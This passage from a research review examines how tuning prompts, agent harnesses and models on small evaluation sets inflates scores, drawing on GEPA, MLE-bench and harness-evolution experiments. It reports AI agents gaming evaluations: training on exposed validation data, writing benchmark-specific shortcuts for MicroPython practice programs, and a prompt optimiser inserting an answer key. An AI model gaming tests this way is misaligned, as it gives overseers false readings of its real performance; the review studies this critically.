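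Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this in published records of hyperparameter searches. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate. A search tries many combinations and keeps whichever has the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when a search replaces one leader with another that has a better validation score but a worse test score. Schneider and colleagues measure it as a share of the real improvement that was available:

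relative overtuning = (final leader's test error − lowest test error of any leader) ÷ (first version's test error − lowest test error of any leader)

Suppose the first version has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 14%, and the final leader has 17%. The search has lost 3 of the 6 points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.5. A value above 1 means the final version is worse than the first.

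About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was below a tenth of the available improvement. In about 10%, the search lost everything it had gained or ended up worse than where it started. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first version's test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio of loss to available improvement is unstable in those runs.

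Almost all of these searches chose their settings at random or from a fixed grid, without using earlier results to decide what to try next, so their overtuning came from the winner's curse alone. In a separate comparison, two methods that learn from earlier scores overtuned slightly more often than random search but less severely, and one of them found settings that did better on test data. Adaptive search is therefore not necessarily worse than picking the best of many random attempts.

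The most useful results for small test sets come from a statistical model that Schneider and colleagues fitted to 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 settings. The smallest runs used 500 examples, 100 of them for validation. For these, the statistical model implies that the winning setting's validation accuracy was too high by about 3 points for a simple linear classifier and 5 for CatBoost, a more flexible method. With 1,000 validation examples, the overstatement falls to about 0.5 points for the linear classifier and 2.5 for CatBoost. Even with 100 validation examples, though, the choice of setting was fairly good, since the winner's true accuracy was only about 1 to 2 points below that of the best setting tried.

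### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. Recht and colleagues found that the neural networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors. When two classifiers disagree on 10% of images, the difference between their scores on 50,000 test images has a standard deviation of only about 0.14 points, by the √(d/n) formula. Arora and Zhang object that the proof behind this explanation assumes models' mistakes on hard examples are independent, which is difficult to verify.

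In theory, having many possible answers also makes overfitting harder. As expected, Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning on two-class problems than on problems with many classes, but they also used different scoring measures for the two kinds of problem. Arora and Zhang doubt that the theoretical result is very relevant to ImageNet, because its proof uses an artificial distribution of data.

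Arora and Zhang argue that large reused test sets have mostly held up because successful methods have short descriptions. A neural network has millions of parameters, but researchers can reproduce it from just the architecture and training recipe, by training their own copy from random starting values. They imagine giving this description to a referee who knows everything published before the test set existed and nothing published since. The description has to spell out any technique invented later, because the technique may have become popular for doing well on that test set.

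For ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, the estimated description length is between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how English text is counted and whether the referee already knows AlexNet's recipe. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. With 50,000 test images, the description-length bound guarantees a true error below 7.4% for the shortest description and below 9.5% for the longest. With 40 test cases, the bound would give no guarantee for descriptions of these lengths.

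### Compressing a research agent's discoveries

Bertran and colleagues could test this explanation with AI agents because the fresh agent that received the short prompt had no memory of the first agent's search. The table lists their eight tasks and the number of validation examples used in the ordinary runs and in a later test designed to cause overfitting.

| Task | Ordinary runs | Overfitting test |
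|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 500 |
| Generating images | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Language modelling | 5 million tokens | 5 million tokens |

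In the ordinary runs, the first agent's validation and held-out results stayed close on every task. Prompts of 32 and 64 tokens each failed at 3 of the 41 checkpoints. All the failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompts had left out important details. One successful CIFAR-10 prompt listed only the network's layers and a few training settings.

The language modelling strategy was the longest, with about 30 changes from the default. It still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8. To check that the prompts were responsible for the results, the researchers also gave fresh agents a blank prompt on six tasks. These agents did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt.

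One agent was told only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, it matched or slightly outperformed an agent that saw the full score, as measured on held-out data. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. The agents evidently gained little from the exact scores, because the changes that mattered were large enough to show up as a win or loss.

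In the overfitting test, the researchers let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score. The researchers also shrank the validation set on five tasks, and on two they added wrong labels, which reward memorisation. The agents trained on the validation data even on the three tasks where the validation set kept its full size, so a small set was not necessary for this kind of cheating.

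Compression flagged all 38 checkpoints where the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, and falsely flagged 6 of the other 64 (9%). It separated blatant cheating from ordinary progress very well, but the experiment is weaker evidence about mild overfitting. The 10% threshold is relative, so a support agent that scored 82.5% on its tuning cases and 76% on new ones would count as honest. The agents were also exploiting the data in a way that a short prompt can't pass on, since the fresh agent had no validation examples to train on.

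### Research agents that choose the wrong submission

*MLE-bench* (2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents. An agent builds several models, estimates their quality on validation data, and submits one to be scored against the human leaderboard. Researchers can then use the hidden test scores to check whether the agent chose well.

Early results suggested that agents often chose their final submissions badly. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, cite experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the submission with the best test score was probably also lucky on the test.

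Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that unreliable scoring caused much of the gap. Agents calculated their own validation scores, sometimes with bugs that inflated them, and often changed how they split the data from one attempt to the next. The researchers fixed one split for the whole run, hid the answers from the agent and did the scoring outside its control. They used one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final solution. Performance then kept rising with longer runs, from an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72. They concluded that what earlier work had called overfitting was mostly noise in the evaluation.

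Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a similar pattern. When an agent made a series of independent attempts, the submission with the best validation score ranked 6.8 percentile points below the one with the best test score. When it worked in one long session, the gap was 1.9 points. They think the gap was smaller because an agent in a single session keeps reusing the same validation code, which makes its scores comparable. Running three sessions in parallel on a set of 14 tasks raised the best available submission from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen one only from 66.5 to 67.8.

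Validation scores are still a rough guide to test performance. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), agents' local scores predicted which solution would do better on the test only 72.2% of the time. But further search helps overall. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that extending its agent's runs to 48 hours raised the medal rate on MLE-bench to 76.0%.

A gap between validation and test scores can also arise because the hidden test cases are harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, corrects for this by scoring a fixed reference design on both sets and subtracting its gap from the agents' gap. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the reference design's on the benchmark's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that difference was related to building size, which counts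 for more in the test set.

The failures on other OWE-Bench tasks resemble those that can occur with a small tuning set. One agent had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter, and it measured speed only on those programs. The benchmark's developers analysed the seven tasks on which practice scores predicted hidden scores least well. In five, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones.

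### From thousands of cases to 40

This should reassure the support team from the earlier example only a little, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. It is about 16 times as large with 40 cases as with 10,000. If fitting the chance features of a sample adds half a point to a score on 10,000 cases, a similar degree of fitting could add 8 points on 40.

The team makes far fewer revisions than Kaggle competitors make submissions, but this does not reduce overfitting proportionally. The best score among 20 equally good versions is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4 among 24,000.

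The hyperparameter searches used 100 validation examples, which is closer to the size of a small in-house set. Their validation scores were 3 to 5 points too high, which scales to roughly 5 to 8 points for 40 cases. This is only a rough guide, because the searches chose among settings that nobody wrote in response to particular failures.

A second test set does not help much in detecting overfitting if it is also small. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a check on a search leaderboard with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the private queries, the top system on the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. The drop in rank could be due to mild overfitting or just an unlucky set of 45 queries.

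The support team also uses its test cases differently, putting the lessons from its 40 tickets straight into the prompt because it has no separate training set. Kaggle competitors and the agents in Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs saw scores, not individual failures. ImageNet researchers could look at their models' mistakes, because the labels for the validation images are public, but they mostly responded with general changes to architecture and training. Their models could learn the details from over a million other images.

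The argument from short descriptions is also weaker for small evaluation sets. In a validation set of 5,000 examples, a rule that fixes one case adds 0.02 points, and a 128-token prompt can't hold enough such rules to make a difference. In a set of 40, each rule adds 2.5 points. If a rule takes about 12 tokens, the same prompt can hold ten, worth up to 25 points. A fresh agent with that prompt would reproduce the inflated score, so the compression test would not detect the overfitting.

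## Experiments on tuning prompts with small sets

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tuned prompts on a few dozen cases and then tested the original and tuned prompts on new ones. A language model did nearly all of the editing. The tuning sets were about as small as the support team's, so the results are more relevant to the team than those from ImageNet or Kaggle. In the two experiments with the most runs, between half and two-thirds of the measured gain carried over to the new cases on average, but some prompts gained more than measured and others did worse than the original.

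### How GEPA tunes a prompt

Reflective prompt optimisation automates the support team's loop of reading failures and rewriting the prompt. One widely used program for this is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It needs some training cases, some validation cases and a grader that can explain its scores in words. It keeps a pool of prompts, at first containing only the original, and repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

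1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on a few training cases, often three.
2. Give the transcripts and the grader's comments to a second language model, the reflector, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few cases, and drop it if the score has not risen.
4. Otherwise, run it on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.

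During its search, GEPA favours prompts that have the top score on at least one validation case. Suppose one version of the support prompt passes 30 tickets, while another passes only 25 but is the only one to handle a dispute about customs fees. GEPA keeps the weaker version so that a later edit can build on what it got right. When the search ends, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

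The reflector reads only training cases, and the validation cases serve purely to choose among versions, a division that the support team lacks.

GEPA does improve scores on test cases. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran it three times on each of four benchmarks. The average gain was 0.9 points for school mathematics, 2.8 for questions that require combining several documents, 4.7 for competition mathematics and 6.7 for tasks in a computer terminal.

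### Three runs on a research agent

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. GEPA could rewrite the prompts of the agent's orchestrator, which plans the work and writes the report, and its researcher, which does the searching. A report scored zero if its answer was wrong. Otherwise it scored up to 1, depending on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims, and whether the citations had the right numbers. Model judges assessed relevance and support.

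Many questions came from the same articles, so a random split could have put one question about an article in the training set and another in the test set. A fact that the reflector copied into the prompt during training might then have helped on the test. Lumer and colleagues prevented this with a topic-disjoint split, which puts all the questions from one article in the same set. The training and validation sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics, and the held-out set had 500 tasks on 254 other topics.

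In the first run, GEPA produced six new versions. The best one raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the held-out tasks, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107), so the transfer ratio was 0.39. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation and 0.130 and 0.112 on the held-out tasks, for transfer ratios of 0.45 and 0.76. Across the three runs, the total held-out gain was half the total validation gain.

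With 500 tasks, each held-out gain is accurate to within about 0.03, and all three are clearly above zero. The validation gains are much less reliable. The first run had a larger validation gain than the third but a smaller held-out gain, so a team that picked between those two prompts by validation gain would have picked the worse one.

### Memorised answers that earned nothing

Over the first run, the two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. Nearly half of the final text was an answer key that listed training questions with their exact answers and sources, in sections with titles such as "Known Benchmark Facts". One entry gave the number of languages that a model supports, and another gave the date of a central bank's policy. The answer key appeared in the first edit that GEPA accepted and grew from there.

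Answers to the training questions can't explain the gap between the validation and held-out gains. The training and validation tasks were on different topics, so those answers were no use on the validation tasks either.

The winning prompt gained only 0.090 even on the 24 training questions, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues then wrote 96 new questions on the 12 training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with an answer in the prompt and 0.154 on the others, so including the answers may even have reduced the gain.

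The answers were probably useless because the agent could already find them. It got about 92% of the training questions right with either prompt, and the rest of the score depended on the citations. Some entries in the answer key also differed from the benchmark's answers.

Having the right answer in the prompt helps an agent more when it can't look the answer up. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested prompt tuning on a legal task of this kind, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. The original prompt got 44 of 64 test cases right. The tuned prompt got 47 right when the optimiser had not seen those cases, and 61 when it had used them as feedback. The support team's 17.5-point gain is more like the second gain than the first, because the team scores its agent on the tickets its engineers have been reading.

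### Luck in 24 validation tasks

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to luck in choosing the best prompt on only 24 tasks with inconsistent judges. They point out that the gap varied more across the three runs, from 0.034 to 0.160, than one would expect if it measured memorisation.

The size of the gap roughly fits this explanation. On the held-out tasks, the change in score from the original prompt to the winning one had a standard deviation of about 0.32 per task, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for the average over 24 tasks. By the winner's curse calculation, the best of six equally good prompts would then look about 0.08 better than it really was. The actual gap averaged 0.106. The estimate of 0.08 is on the high side, because the six prompts shared much of their text and so some of the chance variation in their scores. A little overfitting of another kind may therefore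 have contributed to the gap.

They did not test whether a larger validation set would close the gap. In a separate experiment, they had the judges score every report three times, and the gap hardly changed (0.049, against 0.043 with one scoring). Each figure comes from only two runs, but they suggest that inconsistent judging was a minor part of the problem. The choice of the 24 tasks and the agent's luck on them, which repeated scoring can't correct, probably mattered more.

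### Which feedback led to useful rules

The same experiment varied the feedback given to the reflector. Normally the reflector got a separate comment on each part of the score, for example that a link did not work or that a page did not support the claim beside it. In one variant it got only a number. Lumer and colleagues ran each variant twice and scored the resulting prompts on 120 held-out tasks. With detailed comments, scores rose by an average of 0.118 on validation and 0.075 on held-out tasks. With only the number, the average validation score rose by 0.040 and the average held-out score fell by 0.021. They call the detailed comments the causal ingredient, which is plausible but a strong conclusion to draw from two runs per variant.

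This seems to conflict with Bertran and colleagues' results, in which agents stayed honest when they saw only scores. But those agents were choosing among ways to train a model and could learn a lot from a score. The reflector had to work out why a citation was bad, which a score doesn't show. Detailed feedback led to both the useless answer key and the useful rules. An engineer who stopped reading transcripts would be less likely to fit the prompt to particular tickets, but would also have little idea what to fix.

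The useful rules were simple instructions to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection and number the citations in order. To test the rules without the answer key, Lumer and colleagues removed the key from the winning prompt and ran the shortened prompt on 100 held-out tasks. The original prompt scored 0.684, the shortened prompt 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767. The shortened prompt kept 57% of the gain, but the sample is too small to show that it differs from either of the others.

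The researchers describe the shortened prompt as hand-written and conclude that a practitioner could get most of the improvement by writing down the rules. But they made it by deleting text from GEPA's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that an engineer reading the same transcripts would have come up with those rules.

### Cases that improve and cases that break

An edit that raises the score can still break cases that used to pass. In the first run on the research agent, the winning prompt did better than the original on 287 held-out tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Mitra and Mahmud built an optimiser to track such changes case by case. They call a case that goes from fail to pass a recovery and one that goes from pass to fail a regression. With R recoveries and G regressions,

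net change = R − G, and churn = R + G.

The optimiser used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, following instructions, mathematics and privacy. Each run had 40 to 90 cases for tuning and 30 to 66 for testing. Part of each tuning set was labelled "validation", but from the second round the optimiser also gave GPT-5 a list of the validation cases that the last edit had fixed or broken, so those cases guided the revisions too.

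On the hearsay task, one tuned prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed seven of the 49 test cases and broke six, so 13 results (27% of the set) changed for a net gain of one. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini had a net gain of eight from 54 changed results. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of changed results was at least five times the net change.

Churn matters even to a team that cares only about the total, because it determines how noisy the comparison is. The d in the √(d/n) formula is churn as a fraction of all cases. With d = 27% and 40 cases, the difference between two equally good prompts has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Variation between runs of the same prompt seems to cause little of the churn. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 test cases, one result changed, while an edited prompt changed ten results on a set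 of the same size.

Of the 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. Validation accuracy rose by 7.9 points on average and test accuracy by 5.2, a transfer ratio of 66%. (The paper also gives the ratio as 61%, but its results for the individual runs average out to 66%.) Of the 12 runs in which validation accuracy rose, nine also improved on the test and three did slightly worse on it.

Two runs account for more than half of the total test gain. In one, the new prompt told the model to list every requirement in a request and check its draft against the list, and test accuracy rose from 42.9% to 66.7%. In the other, the task was to remove private details from a request before sending it to an outside model, and test accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.1%. Both improvements were larger on the test than on validation. Across the other 15 runs, the average gain was 6.4 points on validation and 2.5 on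 the test, a ratio of 0.40. Leaving out the two best results is a little unfair, but it shows how much the average depends on whether the original prompt lacked an instruction that nearly every case needs.

It can be hard to tell from a prompt's text whether it will work on new cases. The hearsay prompt that fixed seven cases and broke six contains a careful six-step legal procedure and mentions no particular case. It raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but test accuracy by only 2 points. GPT-5 was instructed not to reuse the scenarios it had seen, and a search for shared eight-word sequences found almost no copying in any of the final prompts.

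Choosing the version with the best validation score does not fully explain the shortfall either. In eight of the 17 runs, Mitra and Mahmud kept the last version instead, and those runs still averaged 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test. With sets this small, the difference could be chance, but one would also expect it if GPT-5 was fitting its rules to the cases it had read.

They also tested whether it helps to tell the optimiser what its last edit fixed and broke. They ran the hearsay task five times with this information and five times without it. With it, results changed on an average of 3.1 of the 25 cases in the main tuning set in each round, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy ended more than 5 points below the original prompt's in both groups, so the more careful edits did not generalise better.

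### When tuning made things worse

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tuned a panel of three model judges that decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The judges play a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and a fixed rule combines their votes. Ji used a method based on GEPA to tune the prompts in several orders on a development set of 24 cases. The original panel got 15 cases right. The panels tuned starting from the skeptic's prompt and from the domain expert's prompt each got 16.

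On 120 held-out cases, the original panel scored 53.3%, the skeptic-first version 59.2% and the domain-first version 50.8%. The last two had tied on the development set, and the gap of more than 8 points between them here is unlikely to be chance. The skeptic-first version solved every case that any of the other tuned versions solved, so it alone solved all ten cases on which it and the domain-first version disagreed. If the two were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result would be about 0.2%.

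The evidence that the skeptic-first version beats the original is weaker. The new version fixed seven cases and broke none, but it was the best of seven alternatives, and after correcting for that the result is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11). Repeated runs of the original panel also varied by about 3 points. A second set of 120 cases showed a similar gain of 5 points. In all seven fixed cases, the original panel had abstained, which counted as wrong, and the new prompt made it commit to an answer. Committing to an answer is a general rule, so the improvement would plausibly carry over to new cases.

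In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) ran a home-made version of GEPA on hard arithmetic problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. Average test accuracy over five runs fell from 62.4% with the original prompt to 34.0% with the tuned one. Singh's explanation is that each case makes up 3.3% of the training set, so a cluster of similar failures can push the prompt toward a narrow strategy. Untuned prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 68% to 70%.

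There are good reasons to doubt the size of this drop. The original prompt scored 62.4% on the test problems but only 33.3% on the training problems, which is improbable if the two sets were similar and Singh ran them in the same way. The tuned prompts' 34.0% is suspiciously close to the original's training score, so a difference in how Singh ran or graded the two sets might explain much of the drop. Some of the training scores are also impossible with 30 problems, as the paper's appendix notes. When Li and colleagues ran GEPA on easier arithmetic problems with a different model, accuracy rose slightly.

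*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports eight tuning runs on two models small enough to run locally, and one run shows a clearer reversal. It used SkillOpt, an optimiser that makes limited edits to a document of instructions and keeps only those that improve the validation score. SkillOpt's own instructions also forbid adding answers to particular cases. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the run gained 15.6 points on the cases used for selection but lost 3.2 on held-out ones. The two measures differ somewhat, so the exact ratio of gain to loss means little, but the held-out score clearly fell. The gains from two GEPA runs on mathematics did carry over to held-out cases.

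### Narrow rules and longer prompts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, argue that prompts fail on new inputs because repeated editing makes them longer and fills them with narrow rules. For a task about counting objects, "list each item one by one before giving the total" is a broad rule. "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables" is a narrow one, which helps with the case that prompted it and very few others. They define a prompt's inefficiency as

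inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules),

where a rule's scope, between 0 and 1, is how relevant it is on average across the inputs that the prompt might receive. A long prompt is fine by this measure if its rules are broad. Nobody can calculate scope exactly, so the formula is mainly a way of describing the problem.

Their program, TextReg, addresses both factors. Before each rewrite, a language model classifies the proposed corrections as general rules, patches for particular cases or matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. TextReg gives more weight to corrections that recur. After each rewrite, it checks whether the prompt has become longer or narrower, and if so, it requests a shorter or more general version next.

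Fu and colleagues compared TextReg with TextGrad, an optimiser without TextReg's controls, and with a standard prompt that only asks for step-by-step reasoning. They tuned prompts on three reasoning tasks and tested them on harder or related ones, for instance tracking five or seven shuffled objects after tuning on three. They ran the tests on four models other than the one used for tuning. TextGrad's prompts did worse than the standard prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons, while TextReg's did so in two. TextReg's largest advantage over TextGrad was 11.8 points.

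This is good evidence that controlling narrow rules helps when the task changes. It is weaker evidence that this control helps on new cases of the same kind, because the harder tasks and different models also introduce distribution shift.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no ordinary overfitting when they tested a similar type of optimiser. The optimiser revised prompts 100 times over ten passes through 30 training questions. Training accuracy levelled off after the first pass, and the researchers did not see it rise while test accuracy fell, which is the usual sign of overfitting. When they trained the optimiser on wrong answers, it did not learn them, and test accuracy did not fall significantly.

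They think this is because the optimiser mostly improved general habits, such as reasoning in steps or keeping answers short enough to finish, and rarely learned anything from a particular question. This explanation fits the research agent, whose memorised answers also had no effect, but not the 61 out of 64 on the hearsay cases, where seeing the cases helped a great deal. The type of task and the optimiser's instructions therefore probably both matter.

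One of their most successful prompts told the model, falsely, that every puzzle in a set of logic puzzles about liars had a definite answer. "Unknown" is occasionally correct, but the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer, so the prompt raised accuracy on new puzzles from the same source. It would lower accuracy on a set where "unknown" was often correct. Held-out cases from the same source can't reveal a fault like this. A support agent might similarly learn to approve every refund if nearly all the old tickets in its test set ended in a refund.

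### Measured and held-out gains compared

The table puts scores between 0 and 1 on a scale of 100 points. "Scored cases" are those behind the measured gain.

| Experiment | Scored cases | Held-out cases | Measured gain | Held-out gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumer and colleagues, run 1 | 24 | 500 | 20.2 | 7.9 | 0.39 |
| Lumer and colleagues, run 2 | 24 | 500 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 0.45 |
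| Lumer and colleagues, run 3 | 24 | 500 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 0.76 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, average of 17 prompts | 14–32 | 30–66 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.66 |
| Ji, skeptic first | 24 | 120 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Ji, domain expert first | 24 | 120 | 4.2 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Singh, GEPA | 30 | 50 | 6.7 | −28.4 | −4.2 |

The last three ratios are nearly meaningless. Each of Ji's measured gains is a single case out of 24, so one case more or fewer would have doubled the gain or removed it. Singh's measured gain comes from one of the five runs, and the held-out figure has the problems already described. The rows for Lumer and colleagues are the most trustworthy, but they cover only one agent and one kind of task.

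Gains on held-out problems also depend on details of the set-up. Three groups tuned prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on the 30 problems from 2025. According to Mitra and Mahmud's comparison, GEPA's creators raised accuracy from 49.3% to 59.3%. Li and colleagues, also using GEPA, raised it from 46.0% to 50.7%. Mitra and Mahmud's own optimiser lowered it from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

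### Applying the results to human developers

The experiments show that reading a few dozen transcripts can produce rules that work on new cases, but that the score on those transcripts is a poor guide to how well the rules work. Both findings should also hold when people do the editing, because an optimiser like GEPA goes through the same loop as the support team and makes mistakes that engineers could make too.

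The actual ratios may not carry over to the support team, which is in some respects worse off than GEPA was. The team tried 20 versions, while GEPA's first run on the research agent tried six, so the team had more chances to be lucky. It also chose its final version on the same tickets that its engineers had read. An optimiser can start from a very basic prompt and make large, general improvements in its first few edits. The original hearsay prompt, for example, contained little more than an instruction to decide whether the statement was hearsay. A team has already made improvements of that kind by its twentieth edit.

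A pilot in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* shows that tuning a prompt by hand may leave little room for further improvement. Starting from a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA tried ten candidates over ten hours and returned the original. SkillOpt proposed 20 edits, and none passed its validation check.

In other respects, people have an advantage over an optimiser. An engineer who knows the refund policy can see that a rule about blenders is silly, and few would paste 24 answers into a prompt. Engineers also know things about customers that no transcript contains. Li and colleagues found some benefit from this sort of judgment even in a language model. At the end of each run, their agent reviewed all its results and chose or wrote a final prompt, which did not have to be the one with the best validation score. On tasks with little data, this prompt sometimes did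 better on the test than the top-scoring one. But unlike an optimiser, people get tired, check only a handful of outputs and stop when the score looks good enough.

There is little direct evidence on manual tuning. Mitra and Mahmud describe one experiment, from *Trace2Policy* (2026) by Zha and colleagues, in which a person refined the rules for the hearsay task using 30 cases, with 64 more set aside for testing. But in the first round, the person also read the errors on those 64 cases, so those cases were no longer held out. Most of the other experiments also tuned prompts for a single question and answer, while a support agent works through many steps and its developers rewrite its tools and code as well.

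## Experiments on tuning tools and agent code

An engineer who can edit an agent's tools and control code as well as its prompt has more ways to raise the score, including ways that only fit the test cases. The code can even look up answers in a table or skip the language model altogether.

Researchers have automated this kind of tuning in a method called harness evolution. A model called the proposer reads the records of past runs and rewrites the agent's harness, meaning its prompts, tools and control code, while the model inside the agent stays the same. The agent then runs on the tuning set with the new harness, the scores and transcripts are added to the record, and the proposer revises the harness again. Most of the experiments used between 35 and 120 tuning cases, not many more than the support team had.

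### Meta-Harness and AHE

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, propose new harnesses. They gave it a folder containing the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. On a text classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% on the tuning set when Claude Code could read the transcripts, and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

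Lee and colleagues tested their tuned harnesses on separate data for two of their three kinds of task. The harness tuned for text classification beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on test data from the three data sets used in tuning, and by 2.9 points on nine other data sets. A harness that retrieves solved mathematics problems raised five models' average accuracy on 200 new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%, though ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%.

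The third test was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and they tuned and scored the harness on the same tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the tuned harness passed 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They argue that other developers also tune on this benchmark, and that it is too small and expensive to split without weakening the search. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, and point out that hard-coded answers are easier to spot in code than in a model's weights.

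*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a method that stores each part of an agent's harness in its own file. One agent reports why each task succeeded or failed. A second agent edits the files and records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. After the next run, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. Ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2 raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. The 77.0% is the score of the best version from the run, measured on the same tasks used for tuning.

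The second agent's predictions show that the effects of an edit are hard to foresee. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate for guessing.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness contains general engineering experience and is not tuned to one benchmark. They used it unchanged with models from three other families, and success rates rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This is good evidence that the harness doesn't depend on one model. However, they measured these gains on the same 89 tasks, and advice specific to those tasks would help any model.

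They also ran the agent on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The success rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks, which is very weak evidence that the agent's success carries over to new tasks. The agent also used 12% fewer tokens, a useful saving.

### Held-out tasks and equal budgets

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran AHE with a proper split. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repairs 28 of them, into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They also switched off the part of AHE that looks for outside material, because it might import harnesses already fitted to the benchmark. AHE tuned the harness on the training tasks, and the researchers kept the version with the best validation score.

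The average success rate of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help.

Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but even when they tuned and scored on all 89 tasks, the average rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little measured gain to lose. The 34 tasks are also too few to rule out a modest improvement. If two equally good harnesses get different results on a fifth of tasks, the √(d/n) formula gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 8 points for one model. The experiment shows that AHE doesn't reliably improve an agent on this benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about how much of a large gain would carry over.

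GPT-5.4 scored about 75% with the unmodified starting harness on version 2.1, which includes the repaired tasks, compared with 69.7% in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Some of AHE's original gain may therefore have come from working around faulty tasks, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Their other criticism concerns computing budgets. Five rounds of harness tuning let an agent attempt every task five times, so Wang and colleagues compared tuning with five independent attempts using the original harness. In one version, the agent had to pick its best attempt itself, without access to the benchmark's tests. Independent attempts then raised average success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while tuning the harness lowered it to 67.4%.

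In the other version, the tests were available during tuning and for choosing among attempts. Repeated sampling solved 82.0% of tasks. The evolved harness solved 69.7% in a single attempt and 79.0% when counting a success in any of the five rounds.

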